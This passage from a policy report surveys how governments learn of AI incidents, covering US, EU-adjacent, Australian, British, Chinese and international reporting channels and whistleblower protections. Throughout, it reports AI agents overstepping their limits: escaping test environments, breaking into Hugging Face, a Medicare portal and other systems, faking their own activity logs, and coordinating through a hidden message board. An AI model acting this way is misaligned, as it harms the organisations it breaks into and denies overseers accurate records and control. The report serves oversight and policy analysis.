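| Testing agreements with the Commerce Department's AI centre | From August 2024 | Access to new models | None announced |
| White House Accord | September 29, 2026 | Nothing directly | None in law |
| Super Intelligence Force's demand | October 9, 2026 | Immediate notice of incidents | Unspecified |
| Reporting system under Emil Michael | In development since October 15, 2026 | Early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks | Undecided |
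| NIST, NSA and CISA guidance | October 16, 2026 | Reports of control incidents and near misses | None |

### The Commerce Department's testing centre

The oldest of these arrangements involves the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small centre within NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. In August 2024, when the centre was still called the US AI Safety Institute, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after their release. The announcement covered testing and joint safety research but did not mention a duty to report incidents.

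Such tests can show officials that a model is good at hacking before the public can use it. They would probably not have warned anyone about the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during OpenAI's own tests and mainly involved a model the company never meant to release.

Testing is now voluntary under a June 2026 executive order. NSA and CAISSI carry out the tests together, according to a Chinese-language report on a later White House meeting, 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026). CBS News reported in September that a testing framework from August was still unpublished, so outsiders can't check whether it covers what developers should do if a model escapes during a test.

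CAISI would struggle to handle many urgent warnings. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News, reports that it has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also been serving as acting director.

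The centre's independence is also in question. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. In October, the news site The Information reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would work under Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

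Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings that the AI industry dislikes. Others think that staff who work closer to the president will have more influence, and perhaps more money. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding, but CAISSI has stopped publishing its research, so outsiders would have little chance of noticing. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. A developer's warning to CAISSI could reach the White House quickly, but the officials who assess it would answer to people with a political interest in the outcome.

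### The White House Accord

On September 29, Trump and six executives signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips the others train on. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

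1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. Companies should also make sure that their models don't hack into systems or enter them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls and monitoring work, and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
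4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the other three and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

In Mascellino's account, these layers pass information up only as far as the board, and none of them reports to a federal agency. In the Medicare case, the accord might have helped OpenAI's directors learn of the breach in August, but it would have given them no reason to call the Australian government before September.

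The accord could still improve the warnings that do reach officials. In most of the 2026 incidents, developers took longer to notice the problem than to disclose it once they had, and the accord's first two layers deal with noticing. An outside auditor might also have asked why OpenAI monitored many of its training runs but not the tests that led to the Hugging Face incident.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and accepted that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Until then, the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", and the Associated Press found that the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Cairncross have since taken charge of a working group on the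 accord.

### The demand for immediate notice

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4. Its chair is Jay Clayton, and its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency; Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary for research and engineering.

The task force first acted five days later, after Anthropic disclosed its model's visa applications. It told developers to report and remedy rogue behaviour by their models at once. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes this as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over these companies. The task force called notification "not optional" in its statement, which Axios published in full, but named no penalty.

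The leaders also warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". But they gave developers little guidance on what to do. "Immediately" could mean within an hour of the first alert or within a day of confirming the cause, and in the Medicare case those two deadlines might have been weeks apart. Anthropic, the first developer to prompt a public warning, had itself reported the visa applications to the government.

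Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) describes the task force as a group of advisers. As advisers, they can't fine a company, but some of them run agencies that can take one to court. The FTC, for instance, can act against deceptive business practices. If a developer published a promise to disclose incidents within 12 business days and then hid one, the FTC could argue that the company had deceived its customers. The FTC would find it harder to pursue a developer that had made no such promise.

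In an interview, Michael also vowed to use executive powers, including export controls, against AI companies that don't cooperate with the government (The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*). Export controls could cut a developer off from its foreign customers, so the threat is serious, but they are poorly suited to punishing a late incident report. A government is unlikely to shut an American company out of Europe for taking three weeks to report a false police tip, and developers know this.

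### The reporting system assigned to Emil Michael

The task force held its first formal meeting on October 15 and adopted its charter, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. That started a 120-day period, ending February 12, 2027, for deciding how the government should handle advanced AI. The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability". According to a White House account that Stan cites, the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

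Michael's job is to build a system through which developers warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training) and other problems. As Hoefer points out, the system's scope differs from that of the federal guidance on control incidents, which concerns agents that cross a boundary without anyone directing them to. If a criminal used a jailbreak to make a model write ransomware, the developer should report it through Michael's system, but it would not be a control incident. An agent that left its test environment on its own and did no damage would be a control incident, but Michael's system might cover it only under "other problems".

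Reports of jailbreaks could overwhelm officials. Users constantly try to trick popular chatbots, and most successful attempts produce nothing worse than mildly offensive text. But officials would need to know about a jailbreak that reliably extracted instructions for a biological weapon. A useful rule would therefore have to set a reporting threshold based on what the jailbreak made possible, and developers and officials will probably disagree about where to set it.

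The system was still being developed in mid-November. At the task force's meeting on November 12, Michael described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents and sharing cybersecurity information, according to Reuters. He has been writing the standards with the companies, 金融界 reported. That should make the standards practical, but it also lets developers help decide which of their own failures they must report. Neither account of the meeting gives a deadline for reports, a definition of a reportable event or a start date for the system.

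The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, six weeks before the 120-day window closes, so developers may have to set up procedures for the states' 72-hour deadlines and then revise them to meet federal requirements. A strict federal standard could eventually simplify compliance in California, which can accept such a standard in place of its own.

The task force does not include CISA, which already works with the operators of critical infrastructure. In *As the White House touts its AI task force*, Geller (2026) reports that experts say the group could struggle to work with those operators on AI security without the agency. CISA's absence also matters for incident reports, because if a developer warned Michael's office that its agent had entered a water company's network, somebody would have to reach the right engineer at that company within hours.

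### What the federal guidance recommends

The day after the task force's first meeting, NIST, NSA and CISA published their guidance on control incidents. It contains ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, so it covers the settings in which most of the 2026 incidents happened.

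Several of the recommendations on preparation address faults that those incidents exposed:

- **Network access.** Agents should reach only the sites on an approved list where possible, through a gateway that the operator monitors. A list without the State Department's website would have stopped the visa applications.
- **Communication between agents.** Operators should restrict it to intended channels and use infrastructure that they discard after a single use. OpenAI's agents had organised themselves through a hidden message board and a dormant German wiki.
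- **Instructions.** Operators should state the limits of a task clearly. Anthropic's instructions in the Philadelphia case ruled out destructive submissions but not ordinary forms.
- **Incoming reports.** Developers should have a channel through which outsiders can report incidents to them. When Hugging Face found an AI agent in its systems, it didn't know whose agent it was, so a channel at one developer would have helped only if Hugging Face had known to use it.

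NIST, NSA and CISA also tell operators to assume that agents will often find and exploit security flaws. Companies should set criteria for recognizing incidents in advance, score their severity, and rehearse how they would detect, contain and report one. OpenAI could have learned from a rehearsal that it had no good contact at Services Australia, before it sent its warning to a public inbox in the middle of the night.

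After an incident, developers should preserve the evidence, reconstruct what the agents did and look for the root cause. They should keep logs that are hard to tamper with. The agents in the July break-in faked parts of their own activity logs, so an investigator who relied on ordinary logs could have reached the wrong conclusion. Developers should also write an after-action report that describes the incident, its causes and the response.

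The search for a root cause could also extend to training methods, as it did when OpenAI reviewed its training runs after the break-in.

The recovery stage has one practice, which is to verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume. OpenAI restarted its tests in July after repairing the internal service that its agents had overloaded. Five days later, the agents began to break into Hugging Face. Under the guidance, OpenAI should have checked before restarting that its agents could no longer get out. That check might have led staff to revisit what their colleagues had seen in May.

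The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. According to Hoefer, the guidance sets up channels for sending information about incidents and near misses to NIST, NSA and CISA. A developer can therefore report a near miss to the federal government even if no state or EU law would require reporting the near miss alone. NIST writes standards, NSA gathers foreign intelligence and protects military and intelligence systems, and CISA helps civilian agencies and companies defend themselves. A developer with an urgent problem would do best to call the agency that can act on it, which is usually CISA for a break-in at an American company.

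NSA's summary of the guidance is a little narrower than the text. In a press release on October 20, NSA (2026) described control incidents as actions with "real-world impacts", and gave unauthorized network activity, the removal of sensitive data and the compromise of systems as examples. The guidance also includes incidents that affect nobody outside the company. A compliance officer who read only the press release might not report an escape that staff contained in time, although it could reveal the same weakness as one that affected someone outside the company.

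More federal guidance is on the way. In May 2026, NIST held a workshop on AI incidents that more than 400 people attended. In its report on the workshop, published in November, NIST listed evidence collection, information sharing and a clearer division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work. Dividing responsibilities clearly would matter if, for example, a hospital's AI agent deleted patient records. The hospital would see the damage first, the software company that built the agent would have the agent's instructions, and the model's developer would know how the model was trained.

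*Exploring AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026), a Carnegie Mellon University presentation at the workshop, went much further than the October guidance. It proposed a mandatory repository under federal oversight, so that officials could receive first-hand reports and investigate them. The agencies chose a voluntary approach, though they had few alternatives without a new statute.

### The proposal to ease enforcement

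The administration's tone changed at the task force's November meeting. 金融界 reported that, according to an anonymous official, the task force had urged federal agencies to relax their enforcement over cybersecurity incidents so that AI companies would report serious ones. The task force thought the old criteria for opening a case may be out of date and may discourage companies from sharing important information. It wanted agencies to cap regulatory liability for at least the next 12 months. LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) also reported that the task force was encouraging regulators not to crack down on AI companies whose models carry out cyberattacks.

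A month earlier, the same officials had threatened developers with unspecified consequences. Shortly after the accord, the FTC had also indicated that it might sue AI companies over unsafe products. Its chairman, Ferguson, helps lead the task force and attended the meeting where officials discussed leniency. A developer's lawyers could reasonably ask whether a new report would be met with leniency or legal action.

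The official statement about the meeting suggests that different companies would benefit. According to Reuters, it described ways to encourage operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, to report attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences. These companies would typically be the victims, and protecting a bank that reports an attack on itself is much less controversial than protecting the developer whose agent attacked it. Both accounts may be accurate, since the anonymous official may have described a part of the discussion that the administration left out of its statement.

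Even if every federal agency agreed to the proposal, it would protect a developer from only some legal risks. It could not bind private plaintiffs, the EU or state attorneys general, and those of Alabama and California are already pursuing OpenAI. Only Congress could offer broader protection, because a federal statute can override state law.

Congress also has to decide whether to renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, a 2015 law that supports companies in sharing information about digital threats with each other and with the government. It protects companies from claims under wiretapping or surveillance rules when they monitor their networks for defensive purposes. In November, Reuters reported that the law was due to expire in December. If it lapsed, companies might be more reluctant to look for rogue agents in their traffic and share what they found. But renewal wouldn't help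 with every AI incident, because lawmakers wrote the act with hacking in mind, and a report that a model had invented a murder tip, for example, would contain little that resembles a digital threat.

### Bills in Congress

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in at Hugging Face. The bill would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. It also contains a reporting clause, which the deeplearning.ai article *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes. Developers would have to report five kinds of event:

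- 10 or more deaths
- $100 million in damage
- sabotage of an instruction to shut down
- a model that hides its capabilities or actions from monitoring
- a loss-of-control scenario

This list is considerably wider than California's, which has much higher thresholds for catastrophic harm and covers deception only if it demonstrates a greater risk of catastrophe. The bill would cover a model hiding its actions from a monitor even without evidence of that greater risk.

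But developers would have to report these events only if they happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", which would exclude most of the known cases. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a structured test, while trying to solve a set of 898 hacking problems. The break-ins by Anthropic's models and by Gemini also began in cybersecurity tests. California's exception for evaluations is narrower, so developers might have to report more of these cases under its law.

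The sponsors cite the break-in as a reason for the bill, although its reporting clause would probably not cover it. This may be because the draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion, when a test reaching a real company's servers was still an unfamiliar problem. Lawmakers could fix the clause by applying the exception only while a test stays inside its intended environment. Developers would then have to report any failure that spread beyond that environment, but not those that stayed contained.

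Earlier bills took other approaches. In 2024, Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis proposed a public database of voluntary reports on AI security and safety incidents. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a compulsory testing programme in the Energy Department. Their bill would have required developers to provide information about a model's training and architecture on request, and fined those who released a model without complying at least $1 million a day. It would have given officials more of the training history than any incident-reporting clause, but only if they knew what to request.

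None of these bills has become law. Any that have not passed when the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act would have to reintroduce it. Democrats are planning many AI bills for when they take control of Congress. Trump could veto them, and has said he opposes robust regulation.

### Warning the government about a discovery

Developers sometimes need to alert the government urgently to something a model has discovered. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on December 5, the two companies disclosed that they had told the government about weaknesses they had discovered in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords secret. They said that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and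 were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

The findings would not have counted as a control incident or as a critical safety incident under state law, because no agent had escaped and nobody had been hurt. The closest existing forum may be a group that the White House announced in July, in which AI developers and providers of essential services share information about cybersecurity weaknesses (Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026)). That works well for a flaw in one company's software, which the company can repair. But if there were a general attack on a widely used cipher, repairing every affected system could take years, and each additional person who knew about the attack would make a leak more likely, so a private warning to a few officials is a sensible first step.

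Officials who receive a warning may then make requests of the developer. In early December, *The New York Times* reported that NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. The companies did not announce a pause in their statement. NSA has expertise few other agencies can match, but its interests are mixed because it both protects American secrets and breaks foreign codes. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, since nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

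The episode is encouraging evidence that developers will voluntarily warn the government about discoveries, but not that they will report their own failures. Reporting a new attack on a cipher shows how capable a company's models are and carries little risk for the company. OpenAI spent four weeks preparing the email in which it admitted that an agent had been inside a government's health statistics, a disclosure that exposes a failure and may lead to an investigation.

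## Channels in other countries and between governments

Most governments outside the US and the EU have no reliable way to learn about a serious problem at an American developer. They depend on the developer, a victim or another government to tell them. Australia learned about the Medicare break-in from an email that OpenAI sent 12 weeks after the break-in. Australia and Britain are now working on laws that could apply to foreign developers. China already has very short reporting deadlines, but they apply to damaged networks and stolen data.

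| Channel | What it carries | Urgent warnings? | Must a foreign developer use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, now | Whatever a developer volunteers | Possible, with no deadline | No |
| Australia, planned for 2027 | Incident reports | Yes | Yes, if the law passes as announced |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Access to models for testing | Only if a developer volunteers them | No |
| Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Perhaps reports of serious incidents and near misses | Undecided | Undecided |
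| China's incident reporting measures | Reports of serious harm to networks and data | Yes, within one or four hours | Only if it operates a network in China |
| OECD framework | A common format for describing incidents | No | No |
| G7 Hiroshima process | Periodic reports on risk management | No | No |
| Paris Call | A promise to work on rapid alerts | Not yet | No |
| Network of AI institutes | Evaluation methods and results | No | No |

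### Australia

Prime Minister Albanese expressed "extreme concern" to Sam Altman, questioned OpenAI's delay and ordered a forensic investigation, according to Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026). The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet then led a review with the security agencies and Services Australia. In its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, the department called the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate and wrote that the government "should demand major improvements in incident reporting from AI companies".

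OpenAI's offer to work with Australia on disclosure and its new local taskforce give officials a contact at the company, but neither obliges OpenAI to alert them. PM&C also recommended encouraging developers to do more research, training and safety work in Australia to give the government more leverage over them, since a country has little leverage over a company whose staff and computers are all abroad.

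On November 10, the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). One was to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which was already under discussion in September (The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026)). The government now plans to make reporting compulsory and create a regulator, according to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, expects the legislation in early 2027 and says it would also require independent evaluations of models. The government has promised "significant penalties" (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown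 after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026)) but has not specified them.

The recommendation covers "misaligned behaviour" as well as break-ins by agents. If the law keeps that wording, developers might have to report a model that faked its logs or sent police a false tip, even if nobody was hurt. The US state laws don't clearly cover either case. The law's effect would depend largely on how lawmakers define the term and how long they give developers to report.

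The government will also look at options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Hacking laws often depend on intent. Fischer and Presta point out that under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prosecutors must prove that an attacker intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, which is difficult if an AI agent acted on its own. Under a failure-to-prevent offence, prosecutors would typically have to show only that the company did not stop the break-in, and the company could defend itself by proving it had taken proper precautions.

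Requiring developers to report incidents would fix only part of what went wrong in the Medicare case. PM&C found that the government's procedures had been designed and tested for malicious cyberattacks and were not suited to identifying a new kind of incident. Because officials were unsure whether the break-in was new, they did not consider its wider implications early on. Even if a developer met a 24-hour reporting deadline, officials could still treat the incident as an ordinary software flaw.

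### Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, has more than 100 technical specialists who test advanced models. It is not a regulator, and developers cooperate voluntarily. In 2024, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI let the institute and its American counterpart test new versions of their models before release. The tests covered the models' abilities in areas including biology, hacking and software development. The institute began evaluating the latest generation of models this autumn, after working with developers and the US government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

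These arrangements let the institute examine models that developers choose to submit. Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action by a developer if the institute considers a model less safe than the developer does. The committee listed ten gaps in British policy, including the absence of compulsory incident reporting and weak controls on training and internal use. Both gaps applied to the Hugging Face break-in, which mainly involved an internal model and which OpenAI had no duty to report to Britain.

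In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) describes the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. One difficulty is that developers can withdraw access they give voluntarily, and they might show the institute less if it passed what it learned to an enforcement agency.

The government hopes to fill some of the gaps through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities. On October 12, the government said it would consider how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses under the bill's wider regime. AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament the same day that the government would set up a specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*).

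A week later, the government proposed an amendment on AI cyber incidents, with details to follow in secondary legislation, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes what seems to be the same clause, which it says would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world. Such powers would help officials investigate after a warning, but would not ensure that they receive one unless the later rules also required developers to report.

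It isn't clear that they will. The Cabinet Office plans to work out the details with "the operators who would need to deliver them", which suggests some of the duties may fall on hospitals and utilities. A hospital can report an intruder in its own network, but it has no way of knowing whether an AI agent nearly escaped from a test in California.

### China

China has the shortest deadlines described here. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued its National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures in September 2025, and they took effect on November 1. Network operators must report a serious incident to the authorities within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure within one hour. The law firm Latham & Watkins concludes in *China’s CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures* that the time probably runs from when the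 operator becomes aware of the incident. The operator must then file a detailed assessment within 72 hours and a final report within 30 days, according to Allcom's *China’s New Cybersecurity Law Demands Faster Incident Reporting From Companies*.

The reporting duty covers domestic and foreign operators of networks in China, but only for incidents above a threshold. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) gives the example of a leak of more than one million citizens' personal information. Allcom also lists financial losses above 5 million yuan (roughly $700,000).

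A misbehaving AI model could cause an incident of this kind, but misbehaviour alone would probably not be reportable. The typical case in CMS's *China Releases Administrative Measures for the Reporting of National Cybersecurity Incidents* is a hacker who breaks into a company's network and steals customer information. Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) says the measures add no substantive duties to those in China's existing cybersecurity and data laws, so they are unlikely to have introduced one for models that deceive their developers.

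Suppose a Chinese developer's AI agent copies the records of 1.2 million patients from a hospital in Chengdu. The hospital would have four hours to report the theft, or one hour if the authorities class the hospital as critical infrastructure. It is less clear whether the developer would also have to report it, because the damaged network belonged to the hospital. If the agent had only faked its logs during a test on the developer's own servers, the developer probably would not have to report it.

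Other governments would hear about the hospital only if the Chinese government chose to tell them. They have particular reason to want such warnings because companies around the world run Chinese open-weight models on their own computers. The developer normally can't see what those copies do, so a fault it found in its own tests might be the only early sign of trouble.

### Agreements between governments

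The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, has designed a common format for reporting AI incidents. *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident, seven of them mandatory, and leaves each country free to decide how to respond. If Japan and Canada both used the format, their officials could see more easily that two reports described the same fault. Somebody would still have to require the reports, receive them and decide which other countries need them.

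The G7's Hiroshima process produced a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Developers can voluntarily report how they apply it through a system that the OECD runs. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* describes the system's purpose as sharing risk management practices in a standard form. A developer might use it to explain how it monitors its agents, and a reader could compare the answer with a rival's. The system would not be used for urgent warnings, such as a report that an agent had broken into a hospital's systems that morning.

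The Paris Call of November 9 comes closest to a promise of urgent warnings. Its signatories committed to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems" and called rapid alerts essential. The text, reproduced in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), covers serious cyber incidents, AI control incidents and other important warning signs of serious harm. Information could pass between companies, between governments, or between the two groups.

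The practical commitment is much weaker. The signatories recognised the value of strengthening existing arrangements and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They did not set a deadline, define a serious incident or name an office to receive alerts. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the French group CeSIA complained that the Call lacks teeth. The alerts would sensibly build on existing arrangements for cyber incidents. National cybersecurity teams already warn each other about attacks, so governments could add AI incidents to their work faster than they could build a new system.

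The Dutch government lists nine countries as signatories to the Call, including Britain, Canada and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The list does not include the US, China, Australia, Google, Meta or xAI. The Call is open to new signatories, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026).

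Government AI institutes also have a network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The signatories in Paris saw its role as making evaluation methods and results more comparable and accessible across countries. That could help a small institute repeat a British test instead of designing its own. This work is slow and technical, and it doesn't require members to alert each other when they hear about an incident.

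A treaty could create such a duty. The British parliamentary committee is gathering evidence on how the UK might secure a global convention on AI safety during its G20 presidency in 2027.

### A break-in at a Kenyan hospital

Suppose that on Friday, March 5, 2027, an American developer is testing an unreleased model on medical research tasks. One of its agents can't find the figures it needs, breaks into the patient database of a hospital in Nairobi and copies 40,000 records. Nobody is hurt, and the hospital's systems keep working.

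The developer might not send a warning because it hasn't yet recognised the incident, and the hospital might not notice it at all. Developers took up to about three months to recognise some of the 2026 incidents.

Suppose the developer's staff confirm the break-in on Monday, March 15. US state laws and the EU's rules probably wouldn't require a report, because nobody was injured, the model was unreleased and the hospital is outside Europe. Voluntary US federal guidance recommends telling both the victim and the government.

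If the developer does write to the hospital, its message has to reach someone who believes it. An email from an unfamiliar American company, saying that its AI has broken into the hospital's systems and asking for a call, looks a lot like a scam, and a hospital without a security team might delete it.

The developer could also tell CISA, which could contact Kenya's national cybersecurity team. This is probably the fastest reliable route, but it depends on American officials deciding to pass the warning on. They might hold it back while they check whether American hospitals have the same weakness.

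The British government might also learn of the problem if the developer reported it to the AI Security Institute. But the government wants to restrict international information sharing under its bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, Britain's intelligence alliance with the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. If that limit applied to the developer's report, British officials could tell Norway but not Kenya. Kenya is a founding member of the network of AI institutes, but members use that network to share evaluation methods. Kenya is also missing from the Dutch list of signatories to the Paris Call.

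Even a warning that reached Nairobi might go no further than the cybersecurity team. The team could reset the hospital's passwords, close the flaw and record the incident as an ordinary intrusion. That would protect the patients, but nobody would tell neighbouring countries that the developer's agents were escaping their test environments.

If the hospital were in Sydney and Australia had passed its planned law by then, the developer would have a legal deadline. If the hospital were in Shanghai, it might have to report the theft within an hour of discovering it, if enough records were involved. But the hospital probably couldn't tell officials whose agent was involved, just as Hugging Face couldn't in July.

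## Alerts from employees, affected parties and outside investigators

Governments usually learn of an AI incident when a developer's managers decide to tell them. Employees, victims and outside investigators can alert governments without waiting for the managers, but they all face obstacles. An employee may know about a training error but have no legal right to disclose it. A victim can see the damage but often can't tell whose model caused it. Outside investigators mostly see what the developer agrees to show them.

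### Employees

In May 2024, the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned over safety concerns, refused to sign. Altman apologised, and OpenAI released former employees from the promise. The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking developers to let staff warn the public about risks. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because they focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried the signatories came from legal conduct.

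California's SB 53 partly addresses that complaint. It protects "covered employees", a term that the definitions on FindLaw limit to those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of SB 53, or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk even if nobody has broken a law. They can go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. Developers may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to stop them.

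It isn't clear how many people this covers. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* suggests a court could read the definition to include everyone who works on information security, or only the few safety staff who deal with catastrophic risks. The danger must also be very large. An employee who expected a model to cause 40 deaths could not rely on this part of the law, whereas New York's general whistleblower law covers a serious danger to one person.

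An older California law still gives other employees some protection if they report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law, including SB 53, to a government agency or a manager. Neither law covers contractors, although developers often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns. According to the statute's text on FindLaw, the company must send monthly updates to the person who raised a concern and share the concerns and its responses every quarter with officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused. This could get a warning past a manager who wanted to ignore it. But it might not have helped the OpenAI team that in late May saw agents using the internet without permission, because nobody had been hurt and it would have been hard to show a catastrophic risk.

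An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If the employee shows that their report probably contributed to a dismissal, for example, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A judge can order temporary relief, which stays in force during an appeal. A private lawsuit is a more serious threat to the developer than the state's fine for retaliation, which is $10,000 per violation, or 0.002% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in sales.

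A protected report may still achieve little. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to act if the developer hasn't broken a law, and that no federal agency has established authority over these risks. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* adds that it is unclear whether a member of Congress is a "federal authority". From 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymized annual summary of covered employees' reports, which should at least show whether anyone is using the law.

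The EU accepts reports from more people. In November 2025, the AI Office launched an online tool for employees, contractors, shareholders and managers of AI companies (Pingen, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, 2026). They can write in any official EU language, attach documents and stay anonymous. Officials can ask follow-up questions through a secure inbox without learning who the person is (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). This is useful for training errors because the first message may lack the detail officials need to decide which records to demand. Legal protection against retaliation began on August 2, 2026, under the EU's Whistleblower Directive (Creatives Unite, *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*, 2025).

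Congress has not passed an equivalent. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect people who warn Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers about a security flaw or safety failure, and those who lost their jobs for doing so could get them back, with double the pay they missed. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups have endorsed the bill. In June 2026, LegisLetter's *S. 1792* still listed the bill's latest action as its referral to a committee on May 15, 2025. Like the other pending bills, it will lapse if it hasn't passed by January 3.

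### A training error missing from a system card

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco maintains a large developer's training software. She discovers that a grader could read 5% of a model's chains of thought. The developer doesn't mention this in the model's system card, where it says it keeps the risk of the model escaping control low by monitoring the model's reasoning.

Omitting the training error probably doesn't by itself violate SB 53, which doesn't require developers to publish such errors, but the claim about monitoring might. ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025) explains that a system card can serve as the transparency report the law requires, and that developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the training error has made the monitor unreliable, the card may be misleading.

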